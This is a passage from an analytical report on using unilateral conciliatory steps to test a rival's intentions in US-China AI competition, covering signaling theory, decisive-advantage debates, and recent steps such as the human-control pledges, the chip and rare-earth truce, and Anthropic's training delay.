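A can also lose time, because B can keep working while A waits for an answer. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that if the United States had joined Gorbachev's test halt, it would not have been able to "catch up", as Bidgood and Revill record. He assumed that Moscow had finished its tests, but the worry makes sense whenever the two sides are at different stages. If waiting adds 2 to A's loss, the probe's largest regret rises from 4 to 6.

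The harm from complacency is harder to estimate, and complacency is more likely if the step succeeds. The Joint Chiefs feared in 1963 that a test ban would make the West less vigilant. After a friendly reply, A will be tempted to cut the budget for the sensors and standby forces it needs to take the next step safely.

Allies may take A's restraint as a sign that A will not defend them. Before Bush's cuts in 1991, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and his staff thought the tactical nuclear weapons deployed abroad and at sea were essential for reassuring allies. Pressure was already building within NATO to withdraw them, so the cuts did little damage to allies' confidence. In a worse case, an ally that had relied on such weapons might build its own, and B would face more weapons than before.

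A backlash at home can hurt a leader more than the step itself hurts the country. *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (Freeman, 2025) rates possible American and Chinese gestures as low, moderate or high in cost. It rates seeking agreement on military uses of AI as high-cost for Washington, partly because critics could accuse President Trump of going "soft" on Xi Jinping, but rates seeking talks on guidelines for military AI as low-cost for Beijing. A backlash can also end a series of initiatives early, and a government that stops after promising to persist may look less reliable than if it had never begun.

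The last hidden risk is a wrong inference. In the worked example, A goes back to racing if B stays silent. But A might take the silence as proof of hostility and race harder than it would have without the probe. If that lowers A's payoff by another 5 when B is security-seeking, A's expected regret rises from 4 to 5.5. A bad experience can also undermine later attempts, as Khrushchev's return to nuclear testing in 1961 undermined Gorbachev's halt in 1985.

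Friendly conduct can mislead A too. In February 2019, the day after Washington announced its withdrawal from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles on land in any region until American ones appeared there. According to Dmitry Stefanovich, who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, Russia did not deploy them on any meaningful scale before it ended the moratorium in August 2025. He believes the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe, but he also mentions the argument that Russia lacked the technology and industry to build the missiles. If so, its restraint was no evidence of good intentions.

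### Easy to reverse or hard to dismiss?

Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough to be safe but "large and indisputable enough" to convince the adversary, in the words of the Belfer Center article. These aims conflict. According to Heinrich, Daniel Druckman, who studied the psychology of arms control, thought distrustful rivals have no suitable step to take, because small steps draw no reaction and big ones leave the first mover vulnerable. He also thought reciprocation was more a result of better relations than a cause of them.

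The case for reversible steps is that A does not know its rival's intentions. Jervis, whom Heinrich quotes, described strategies of this kind as having high payoffs if their assumptions about the adversary are right and "tolerable costs" if they are wrong. The costs are tolerable only if A can undo the step. Freeman also favours starting with modest steps, many of which require little more than a statement from a leader, and using them to prepare for harder ones.

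Reversible steps can also last. India and Pakistan have each kept a unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing since 1998, through repeated crises and without a treaty. Rabia Akhtar, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks such restraint is valuable because it buys time and creates "pockets of predictability". This restraint has not led to negotiated limits, and both countries have continued to modernise their forces.

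Bidgood and Revill recommend that a government seeking reciprocation take steps that are "difficult to reverse and sufficiently costly" to show real interest in arms control. They see the flexibility of unilateral measures as a possible liability, because a sudden reversal can be destabilising. Reagan's officials were wary of Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests partly because Moscow could easily end it.

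This advice is about getting a reply, which is different from getting evidence about the rival. But A's credibility also affects what a probe can reveal. If a security-seeking B suspects that A will reverse its step next month, B will stay silent and look exploitative, so a more convincing step raises *q*. The table uses invented but plausible numbers to show how much that might be worth.

| A's first step | Cost | *q* | *m* | Regret if B is security-seeking | Regret if B is exploitative |
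|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse, and B doubts it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| The original probe | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| Costly and hard to reverse | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, but it attracts more mimics | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |

The step that requires the smallest sacrifice from A has the largest regret of the four, because A so often gives up on a rival that would have cooperated. Doubling the sacrifice in the original probe is worthwhile if it makes a security-seeking B much more likely to answer. But a generous opening may also attract mimics by suggesting that more concessions will follow, so A has to save its larger steps until B gives a reply that would require a large sacrifice from an exploitative B.

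Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is a cautionary example. It was roughly the kind of step that Bidgood and Revill recommend, and it helped to produce a treaty, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme.

Their cases also suggest that a government can make a lasting change without weakening itself much. Nixon's renunciation and Bush's 1991 cuts would both have been slow to undo, yet neither involved much strategic sacrifice. Three cases cannot show whether difficulty of reversal or sacrifice matters more to a suspicious rival.

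### Costly without being decisive

A step gives up decisive ground if B could turn cheating into a lasting gain before A could notice the cheating and restore its position. A can accept a step that sacrifices a lot as long as it could detect cheating and recover well before B secured that gain.

The nuclear test moratorium that ended in 1961 was a low-regret step, though only narrowly. The United States needed nearly eight months to resume atmospheric testing, but it could still recover.

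Keeping some strength in reserve makes a sacrifice safer for A. It can scrap finished weapons but keep the factory and the people who know how to build more. It can give up one kind of weapon while another still deters B, as Nixon did. Or it can give up money, secrecy or political standing, for instance by letting in inspectors, which is a real sacrifice but doesn't make A much weaker. Letting in inspectors may not be worth it, though, if what they see would help B get ahead.

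A can also make a reversal politically damaging but still possible. It might promise publicly to give six months' notice before resuming some activity, unless B is caught cheating. A leader who broke that promise without cause would lose standing at home and abroad, so the promise is more convincing than a plain pause. A could still respond at once if it caught B cheating. The exception weakens the promise if A alone judges what counts as cheating, so it works best where both sides can see the evidence.

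A side may be able to reverse a conciliatory step without being able to recover what it lost by taking it. If A pauses work on an AI system, it may be able to restart the same day it decides to, but it cannot get back the months in which B kept working. The pause is a low-regret way to test B's intentions when a lead of a few months matters little, but it may put A decisively behind when such a lead could determine the outcome of the competition.

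## Does the method still work if advanced AI could give one side a decisive advantage?

Some analysts expect that the first country to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. An exploitative rival that hopes to gain this advantage has good reason to make friendly gestures until it does.

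In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States, as the leader in AI, could convince other governments that it would never use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest call such a threat trampling, and a government that feared it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

Their question is close to Osgood's, but a probe reverses the roles. If Washington takes a conciliatory step and Beijing responds, Washington has to ask whether Beijing would have responded differently if it planned to trample the United States later. Most of the reasons Beijing would find an American promise hard to believe also make it hard for Washington to interpret a Chinese reply.

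### Four ways to pay for credibility

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether the amount depends on what it does later. The table uses these four kinds to classify replies that B, the rival in the earlier examples, could make to A's AI initiative. Its examples draw on Patell and Guest and on CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

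| Kind of signal | When B pays | Does the cost depend on B's later conduct? | Possible reply by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, B pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every advanced model before release |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building expensive facilities for testing AI models |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Years of spending on verification and on accounting for the chips in data centres |
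| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, B recovers the cost by keeping its word | Placing AI chips in a third country that could seize them |

B ties its hands by making a public promise it would suffer for breaking. Patell and Guest doubt that it would suffer enough. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gains. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need them.

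If the penalty did exceed the gain from trampling, both types of state in Patell and Guest's model would make the promise and keep it. A would be safe but would learn nothing about B's aims. The one exception in the model is an exploitative state that dreads leaving its advantage unused so much that it would rather fight at once. It would refuse to promise, which would reveal that it is exploitative.

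Sunk costs don't protect A or help it tell which type of rival B is. Suppose that B is on course for a decisive advantage and that A will attack first unless B reassures it. B would lose 10 in the war, whatever its type. Exploiting A would be worth 100 to an exploitative B and nothing to a security-seeking one. A security-seeking B would therefore give up as much as 10 to avoid the war, while an exploitative B would give up as much as 110, because avoiding the war would also let it exploit A. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the exploitative type would also deter the security-seeking type. An offer to give up 50 would even suggest that B is exploitative, since only that type would gain by making it.

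A large prize also stops some replies from distinguishing the types. In the earlier example, an exploitative B would not scrap bridging equipment worth 50 to it for a betrayal worth 100. If the betrayal were worth 1,000, B would sacrifice up to about 364 by the same formula, so it would scrap the equipment.

A reply works differently if it requires B to give up something that would help it gain the decisive advantage. Suppose that winning A's trust adds 50 percentage points to B's chance of gaining the advantage, but giving up the chips that the reply requires subtracts 60. An exploitative B then loses by replying, and the more it values the advantage, the more it loses. But a security-seeking B might also refuse, for fear that A would gain the advantage first.

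Like sunk costs, installment costs fail because B pays them whether or not it later exploits A. Their one advantage for a probe is that B can often stop paying, so B's continued funding of inspections gives A fresh evidence that B has not yet changed its mind about them. A may learn much more from what the inspectors find than from what B spends on inspections.

Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters. These are expensive now but reduce its losses if it goes to war, so they make its threat to fight more believable. For a promise of restraint, the state must instead recover its outlay by keeping the peace. For example, B could put many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If B attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

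A and B would have to agree on how many chips were enough, and a number large enough to matter to B might be more than B's government could accept. B might also use its new power to take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike its victim and the host at the same time. And if the chips were valuable enough to restrain an exploitative B, both types of B would again behave alike.

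Quek tested all four kinds of signal in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. But the threat was to go to war over territory, and respondents had no reason to suspect that the country making it would soon be able to ignore everyone else. That suspicion would make a promise of restraint from a future AI superpower much harder to believe.

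### When power or intentions change

Patell and Guest's power-shift problem is that a state's present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do after a large gain in power. B may respect its neighbours today because it needs their trade and fears retaliation. A cannot observe how much of that respect would remain if B no longer needed or feared anyone. The gain could also weaken the penalties B had accepted beforehand. If AI makes B's economy grow enormously, the loss of a deposit could hurt B much less than it would now. Patell and Guest suggest, speculatively, that states might deposit prized historical artefacts instead, since AI cannot make those more abundant.

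The early US nuclear monopoly is one encouraging precedent. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an interview summary, the two analysts point out that the United States did not use its monopoly to conquer the world, and they credit ethical, political and normative constraints. A Soviet official in 1945 could hardly have counted on those constraints, and a single case is a weak basis for predicting what another government would do with another technology.

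The type-shift problem is that leaders and their aims change, as in Wheeler's objection to GRIT. A large prize may make this more likely, because even the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest calculate that a threatened state prefers to attack once the chance of being trampled exceeds the harm from war divided by the harm from trampling. If war would do the state 20 units of harm and trampling would do it 100, its limit is a 20 percent chance of being trampled.

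That limit is hard to meet. In the earlier examples, the most informative reply left A 82 percent confident that B was security-seeking. If a security-seeking B has a 10 percent chance of turning exploitative before it gains the advantage, A can be only 74 percent confident that B will still be security-seeking by then. The remaining 26 percent risk exceeds A's limit, so even a very good probe would not reassure A if A were sure that B was about to gain a decisive advantage.

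### How likely is a decisive advantage?

Patell and Guest find restraint much more feasible when governments are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether anyone is about to get it, or whether its holder would abuse it. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the advantage is possible and, if it is, a 40 percent chance that B will get it first. The risk of trampling then falls from 26 percent to about 5 percent. If A also expects to catch up with B eventually, B's restraint has to last only until then.

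Doubt about whether AI will bring a decisive advantage also makes probes more useful, but only if B has that doubt. If an exploitative B sees only a one in ten chance of winning a prize worth 1,000, it should value its plan at 100, and it will again refuse to scrap the bridges. A's analysts therefore need to know what B's leaders believe about AI, which may have little to do with what the technology can do.

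Much of the disagreement over what the winner of an AI race would gain is about nuclear weapons. An article from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the winner will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives, and that everyone is in grave danger if it does not.

People who expect AI to give one side a decisive advantage usually base this on how fast AI is progressing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their view that advanced AI will produce new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that can disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI systems rapidly speed up the development of their successors.

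In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming first strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The country leading in AI could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors to stop any surviving missiles. His evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 or 22 percent on administration, most of it for work that AI might do.

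The figures support a less dramatic conclusion. If AI made all the research and administration at those companies free, the remaining costs would still be 31 to 51 percent of the current total, so rockets would become only two or three times cheaper. A tenfold drop would also require much cheaper parts and production, which Pimpale expects. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. The tenfold drop he forecasts would only make the two equally expensive. A much richer country might win an arms race at equal costs, but it would take years and the other side would see it happening.

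OpenAI has described a hypothetical scenario in which AI begins to speed up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the science would have advanced further than today's planners allow for over the whole service life of America's new missile submarines. Research into hiding submarines might speed up too, but navies buy submarines decades ahead, so sensing could improve faster than they can adapt.

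Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that a first strike has to be almost perfect. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of an arsenal of 1,000 warheads, 50 would survive, more than enough to make most leaders regret attacking. Their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, adds that nobody can rehearse a first strike against the actual target, so the attacker would have to risk its own cities on an untested plan.

A large enough lead may also be hard to get. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country with only today's systems. They doubt that it would overwhelm one only slightly behind, and stolen research could keep a rival close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart even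 a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent.

The sceptics have the better case about a disarming strike, because the attacker would have to solve several hard problems at once and would have only one attempt. But they have not shown that a lead in AI would be worth little. An exploitative B could still profit from A's restraint in less dramatic ways, such as through stronger cyberattacks or faster economic growth. Those gains would give it a strong incentive to mimic a cooperative rival, but they would be limited, so some replies would require it to give up more than it stood to gain.

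Governments may, however, act on an exaggerated view of the advantage AI could give them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) examines specific military uses of AI rather than its most general forms. He argues that people tend to overrate a new technology early on and may later underrate it. He also expects states that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. If he is right, a secure nuclear deterrent should also make a frightened B more willing to answer an initiative.

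A can also reduce what B would gain by getting ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of relying entirely on being first. The better A could withstand a period in second place, the less an exploitative B would gain by waiting for its chance, and the stronger the evidence a friendly reply from B would provide.

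### Companies act and governments interpret

In the Cold War, the governments that took conciliatory steps also controlled the weapons. Today, private companies build most leading AI systems, and the governments that would use them against a rival are mostly buyers. If an American company delays a training run, Beijing has to guess whether Washington was involved. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers regularly treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. American officials could easily make the same assumption about a Chinese company.

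Suppose a company in B responds to A's initiative by limiting its own models. A thinks there is an even chance that B's government was behind the decision. If it was, the reply is as informative as the best one above (70 percent likely from a security-seeking B and 10 percent likely from an exploitative one). Otherwise, the company acted for its own commercial reasons and was 50 percent likely to do so under either type of government. Overall, the reply is 60 percent likely from a security-seeking B and 30 percent likely from an exploitative one. It therefore raises A's confidence that B is security-seeking from 40 to 57 percent, rather than to the 82 percent it would reach if A were sure the government was behind the decision.

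A company may also end its restraint for reasons unrelated to either government. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors did. A should therefore not treat the start of a company's pause as proof of good faith, or its end as a sign that B's aims have changed.

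A would learn more from a rule that B's government imposed on all its leading companies. A could then see what the government was willing to give up and whether it could make powerful companies obey. If the government wanted restraint but its companies evaded the rule, A would learn that it couldn't rely on B's promise, even though B's aims were acceptable. In deciding how far to go next, A might find that nearly as bad as learning that B was exploitative.

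### A reply may come too late

Nuclear weapons changed very little during the 19 months of Gorbachev's test halt, but Brundage warns that AI could transform the strategic situation "within weeks or months". In 2025, he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Even if AI took several years longer to reach that point, two governments following the eight-year schedule described earlier might still be exchanging small concessions when they had to make the important decisions.

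Fast AI progress also makes replies harder to interpret. Suppose that in January A offers a mutual limit on training, and B accepts in April. In May one of A's companies discovers a way to train an equally capable model using a tenth of the chips. B withdraws in June. An exploitative B might have been waiting for an excuse, but a security-seeking B would also want to leave an agreement that no longer constrained its rival. A might wrongly conclude that B's acceptance in April was insincere.

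A might also not notice that the stakes had changed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. There is no obvious threshold for ending a series of conciliatory steps either. A could keep making concessions that were safe when planned, unaware that B had since made a breakthrough.

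### What a probe can still reveal

A probe can show that a rival is willing to accept a particular limit now, on particular terms. That is less than knowing what the rival would do with unchecked power, but it may be enough for the next decision. If A wants a six-month limit on large training runs and can check that B observes it, A doesn't need to know whether B's leaders would try to dominate the world if they could, as long as A knows it could recover if B resumed large runs without warning.

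If B accepts a limit that slows its own work, A learns that B prefers the limit to what it expected to happen otherwise, even if B's motives remain unclear. If B also lets A verify compliance, A learns that B values the limit more than the secrecy it gives up. A refusal is harder to interpret, because B may fear espionage or doubt that A would keep to the limit. A can offer a less intrusive inspection and see whether B still objects.

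What a rival's past restraint shows about its intentions depends on what it believed at the time. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. They note that the competition still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Beijing may prefer mutual restraint, or Chinese leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues think policymakers in general are inclined to do. A government that expects no benefit from a technology sacrifices nothing by accepting limits on it, and it may want to escape them as soon as it changes its mind.

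The evidence from a probe therefore goes out of date faster than it did in the Cold War. Patell and Guest recommend continuous diplomacy partly because regular contact gives each government a chance to notice when the other's aims are shifting. If Beijing agreed to a six-month limit, Washington would need to ask again before it expired, and sooner still if either country's models improved sharply.

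## What have the United States, China and AI companies already tried?

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had made several agreements that touched on AI, and one company in each country had held back some of its work. None of these steps follows Osgood's rules closely, and nobody seems to have designed any of them to find out what a rival wanted. The governments mostly bargained, each acting because the other had agreed to act, while the companies acted alone and largely in their own interest.

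| Step | Who moved first | What the first mover gave up | What came back | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of human control over nuclear weapons, 2022 | The United States, Britain and France | Almost nothing | A joint statement by Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Closest to an initiative |
| Rare-earth truce, October 2025 | Both acted together | Restrictions only weeks old | The same from the other side | Bargain |
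| Sale of better AI chips, December 2025 | The United States | Part of its advantage in chips | Few orders | Commercial concession |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States proposed the channel | Almost nothing | China's agreement | Bargain |
| Less hacking material in a Chinese model, October 2026 | Moonshot | Some of the model's ability | No visible response | Unilateral, self-interested |
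| Later start to training a model, November 2026 | Anthropic | At least six weeks | No visible response by early December | Unilateral, partly self-interested |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that people would stay in control of any decision to use their nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms-control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same promise. That month in Geneva, American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November and jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

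Much of this matched what Osgood proposed. Washington and its allies acted publicly without waiting for an agreement, and they maintained their promise for two years while Beijing made no similar statement. But Dean asked for a specific reply, and Washington had no series of larger steps ready to follow the promise.

The promise also gave up very little, because no government is known to have planned to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. The 1963 ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit was similar in that respect. Neither side can check the promise, since satellites cannot show what software a command centre runs. The timing makes Beijing's reply slightly more informative. China had suspended wider nuclear talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, so it made an exception to a policy of refusal. Even so, an American analyst might have thought a security-seeking Beijing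 80 percent likely to make the statement and an exploitative one 70 percent likely. If the analyst had initially been 50 percent confident that Beijing was security-seeking, the statement would have raised that confidence to 53 percent.

The cooperation did not spread. Just over two weeks after Lima, the United States widened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons.

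Biden's successor, Donald Trump, reached a broader agreement with Xi in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise could constrain both armed forces, since they are developing weapons that can act by themselves. But Bessent described it as covering only a "major military operation", and he did not explain how either side would know if the other broke it.

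### Chips for rare earths

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training AI. China can also apply pressure, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many other products.

The two governments spent most of 2025 using these advantages against each other. In April, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The same month Washington stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July Washington allowed the H20 again, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. In late September Washington extended its export blacklist to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. On 9 October China announced much wider controls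 on rare earths.

Negotiators worked out a truce in Kuala Lumpur later that month, and Trump and Xi confirmed it in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls and the United States suspended the September rule, both for a year. China's narrower April controls stayed in force.

The truce was an unusually clear bargain. Each side gave up a restriction it had held for only a few weeks, and only because the other did the same. The truce shows that each government could hurt the other and preferred not to be hurt. It gives little evidence of what either would do if it were no longer vulnerable. Both are working to become less vulnerable, and a government would use the year to find other suppliers whether it was security-seeking or exploitative.

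Both governments may also have learned from the truce that pressure works, which is the lesson Osgood most wanted to avoid. Officials in Beijing could conclude that the October controls made Washington back down, while officials in Washington could conclude that their tariff threats made Beijing back down. Either belief is a reason to start the next dispute with more pressure.

The tariff truce has nonetheless lasted beyond its first few months. In September 2026 the two sides discussed extending the Kuala Lumpur arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In November the truce's future still appeared to depend on another meeting between Trump and Xi, due in Miami in mid-December.

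In December 2025 Trump made what looks more like a unilateral concession. He said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A shortage of chips is among the main things holding Chinese AI companies back, so this was a strategic sacrifice. But Trump presented it as good business and asked Beijing for no step in return. It was also only partly reversible, because Washington cannot recall the chips that Nvidia has already shipped, even if it refuses further licences.

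Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200, as China tried to build its own chip industry. This reveals almost nothing about whether China is an exploitative rival, because either type of rival had good reason to buy little. An exploitative rival might be expected to buy every chip it could before Washington changed its mind, but one planning for a long contest would also avoid relying on supplies that Washington could cut off, as it had with the H20 in April 2025.

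Washington kept the H200 as the best chip China could buy, but on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department put new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) describes Xi calling for cooperation that same week. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls were no closer to being settled after the summit. Osgood had warned against mixing conciliation with threats. A Chinese official trying to judge American intentions that week could have cited the new promise about military AI as a sign of goodwill or the new chip restriction as a sign of hostility.

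### The dialogue and the incident channel

The Geneva talks of May 2024 had no second round under Biden. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI safety but announced few details. Both governments had become more worried in April, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved more capable of carrying out cyberattacks than any earlier model.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports an argument for the talks that comes close to treating them as a probe. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said that Washington learns where China is going with AI by talking to Chinese officials. She also asked whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her remarks are candid about what one side might gain,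 but they also give a frightened Chinese official good reason to say as little as possible, which would make China look evasive even if it were only seeking security.

American and Chinese trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and held a first discussion of AI. At these talks, Bessent pushed for a channel through which each government could warn the other about AI incidents. Xi then made a state visit, and on 25 September the White House announced the channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

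Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the agreed channel or what a warning would contain. The two governments also did not settle on a name for the technology. The White House reported that both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" in its bulletin *Urgent* (2026), and Chinese officials kept using that term.

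Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Both are weak tests of a rival's intentions, because either type of rival would have agreed to set them up. Using the channel would reveal more. For example, a government that reported an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies would be giving its rival useful information.

The two sides also want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda for the November talks, which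 Wallstreetcn republished in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The agenda included common definitions of serious risk, deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for failing to report them. Accepting such consequences would be a bigger concession than agreeing to talk, but there is no evidence that Beijing has formally offered to accept them.

### Did the November exchange take place?

By early December there was no public sign that the talks due in November had taken place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and referred the question to another department. Around 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States had begun work on a new round of talks and that the two governments were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,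 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the exchange as forthcoming and noted that nobody had said who would staff the channel.

Other meetings went ahead. A new US–China trade council met by video on 13 November to discuss tariffs, and Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen six days later. Officials may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough, or they may have met privately. But as late as 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin, described the session only as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting, an agreed definition of an incident, or a working channel.

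A missed date would be weak evidence about either side. Both had promised to attend, so an outsider cannot tell which of them caused the delay, or whether the summit took up everyone's time. The delay does show that even an easy step can be slow. The leaders agreed to new talks in May, and seven months later the public results were one discussion during trade negotiations and a channel that was still being set up.

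### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei wanted to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety work. It will wait 14 days before using each new model to help develop later ones.

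Of the steps so far, this looks most like restraint by a leading competitor. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The effect may be small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

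The forecasters estimate that the delay does very little for safety. What Anthropic gave up is a better measure of its sincerity, and six weeks could matter a great deal to a company with rivals close behind. However, outsiders can't know whether Anthropic would really have been ready in November. Kennedy's promise of June 1963 had a similar flaw. Moving 100 people to other work is harder to explain as the result of a schedule that had slipped anyway.

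Anthropic invited other AI companies to match its delay, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, and Amodei asked Congress for rules. But he departed from Osgood's advice by announcing the delay after it had begun and by asking other companies for a particular response. No other leading company appeared to have matched the delay by early December, though it was too soon to conclude much from that.

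Beijing does not seem to have answered the invitation, which was not aimed at it. TMTPost's *Anthropic首席执行官：已将下一代模型的预训练推迟了至少六周*, a brief item in the Chinese technology press, reported the news the same day without comment. Reactions to Amodei's first essay on the subject, published on 12 September, suggest how Chinese officials might read this one. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called that essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

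Some of this may be the tendency to distrust any proposal from an adversary, but the newspaper also had grounds for suspicion. In May, the month of the Beijing summit, Anthropic had published a policy paper advising Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". The delay is also open to two readings, because protecting model weights is a sensible precaution against criminals but would also close a route by which a Chinese company might catch up. Beijing could therefore see part of Anthropic's restraint as a defensive move against Chinese competitors.

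The delay gives Beijing more evidence about Anthropic than about Washington, because the US government does not seem to have asked for it. It would also be hard for anyone in China to confirm, since companies start training runs privately and can use their chips for other work during a delay.

### Moonshot's step

A month earlier, on 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

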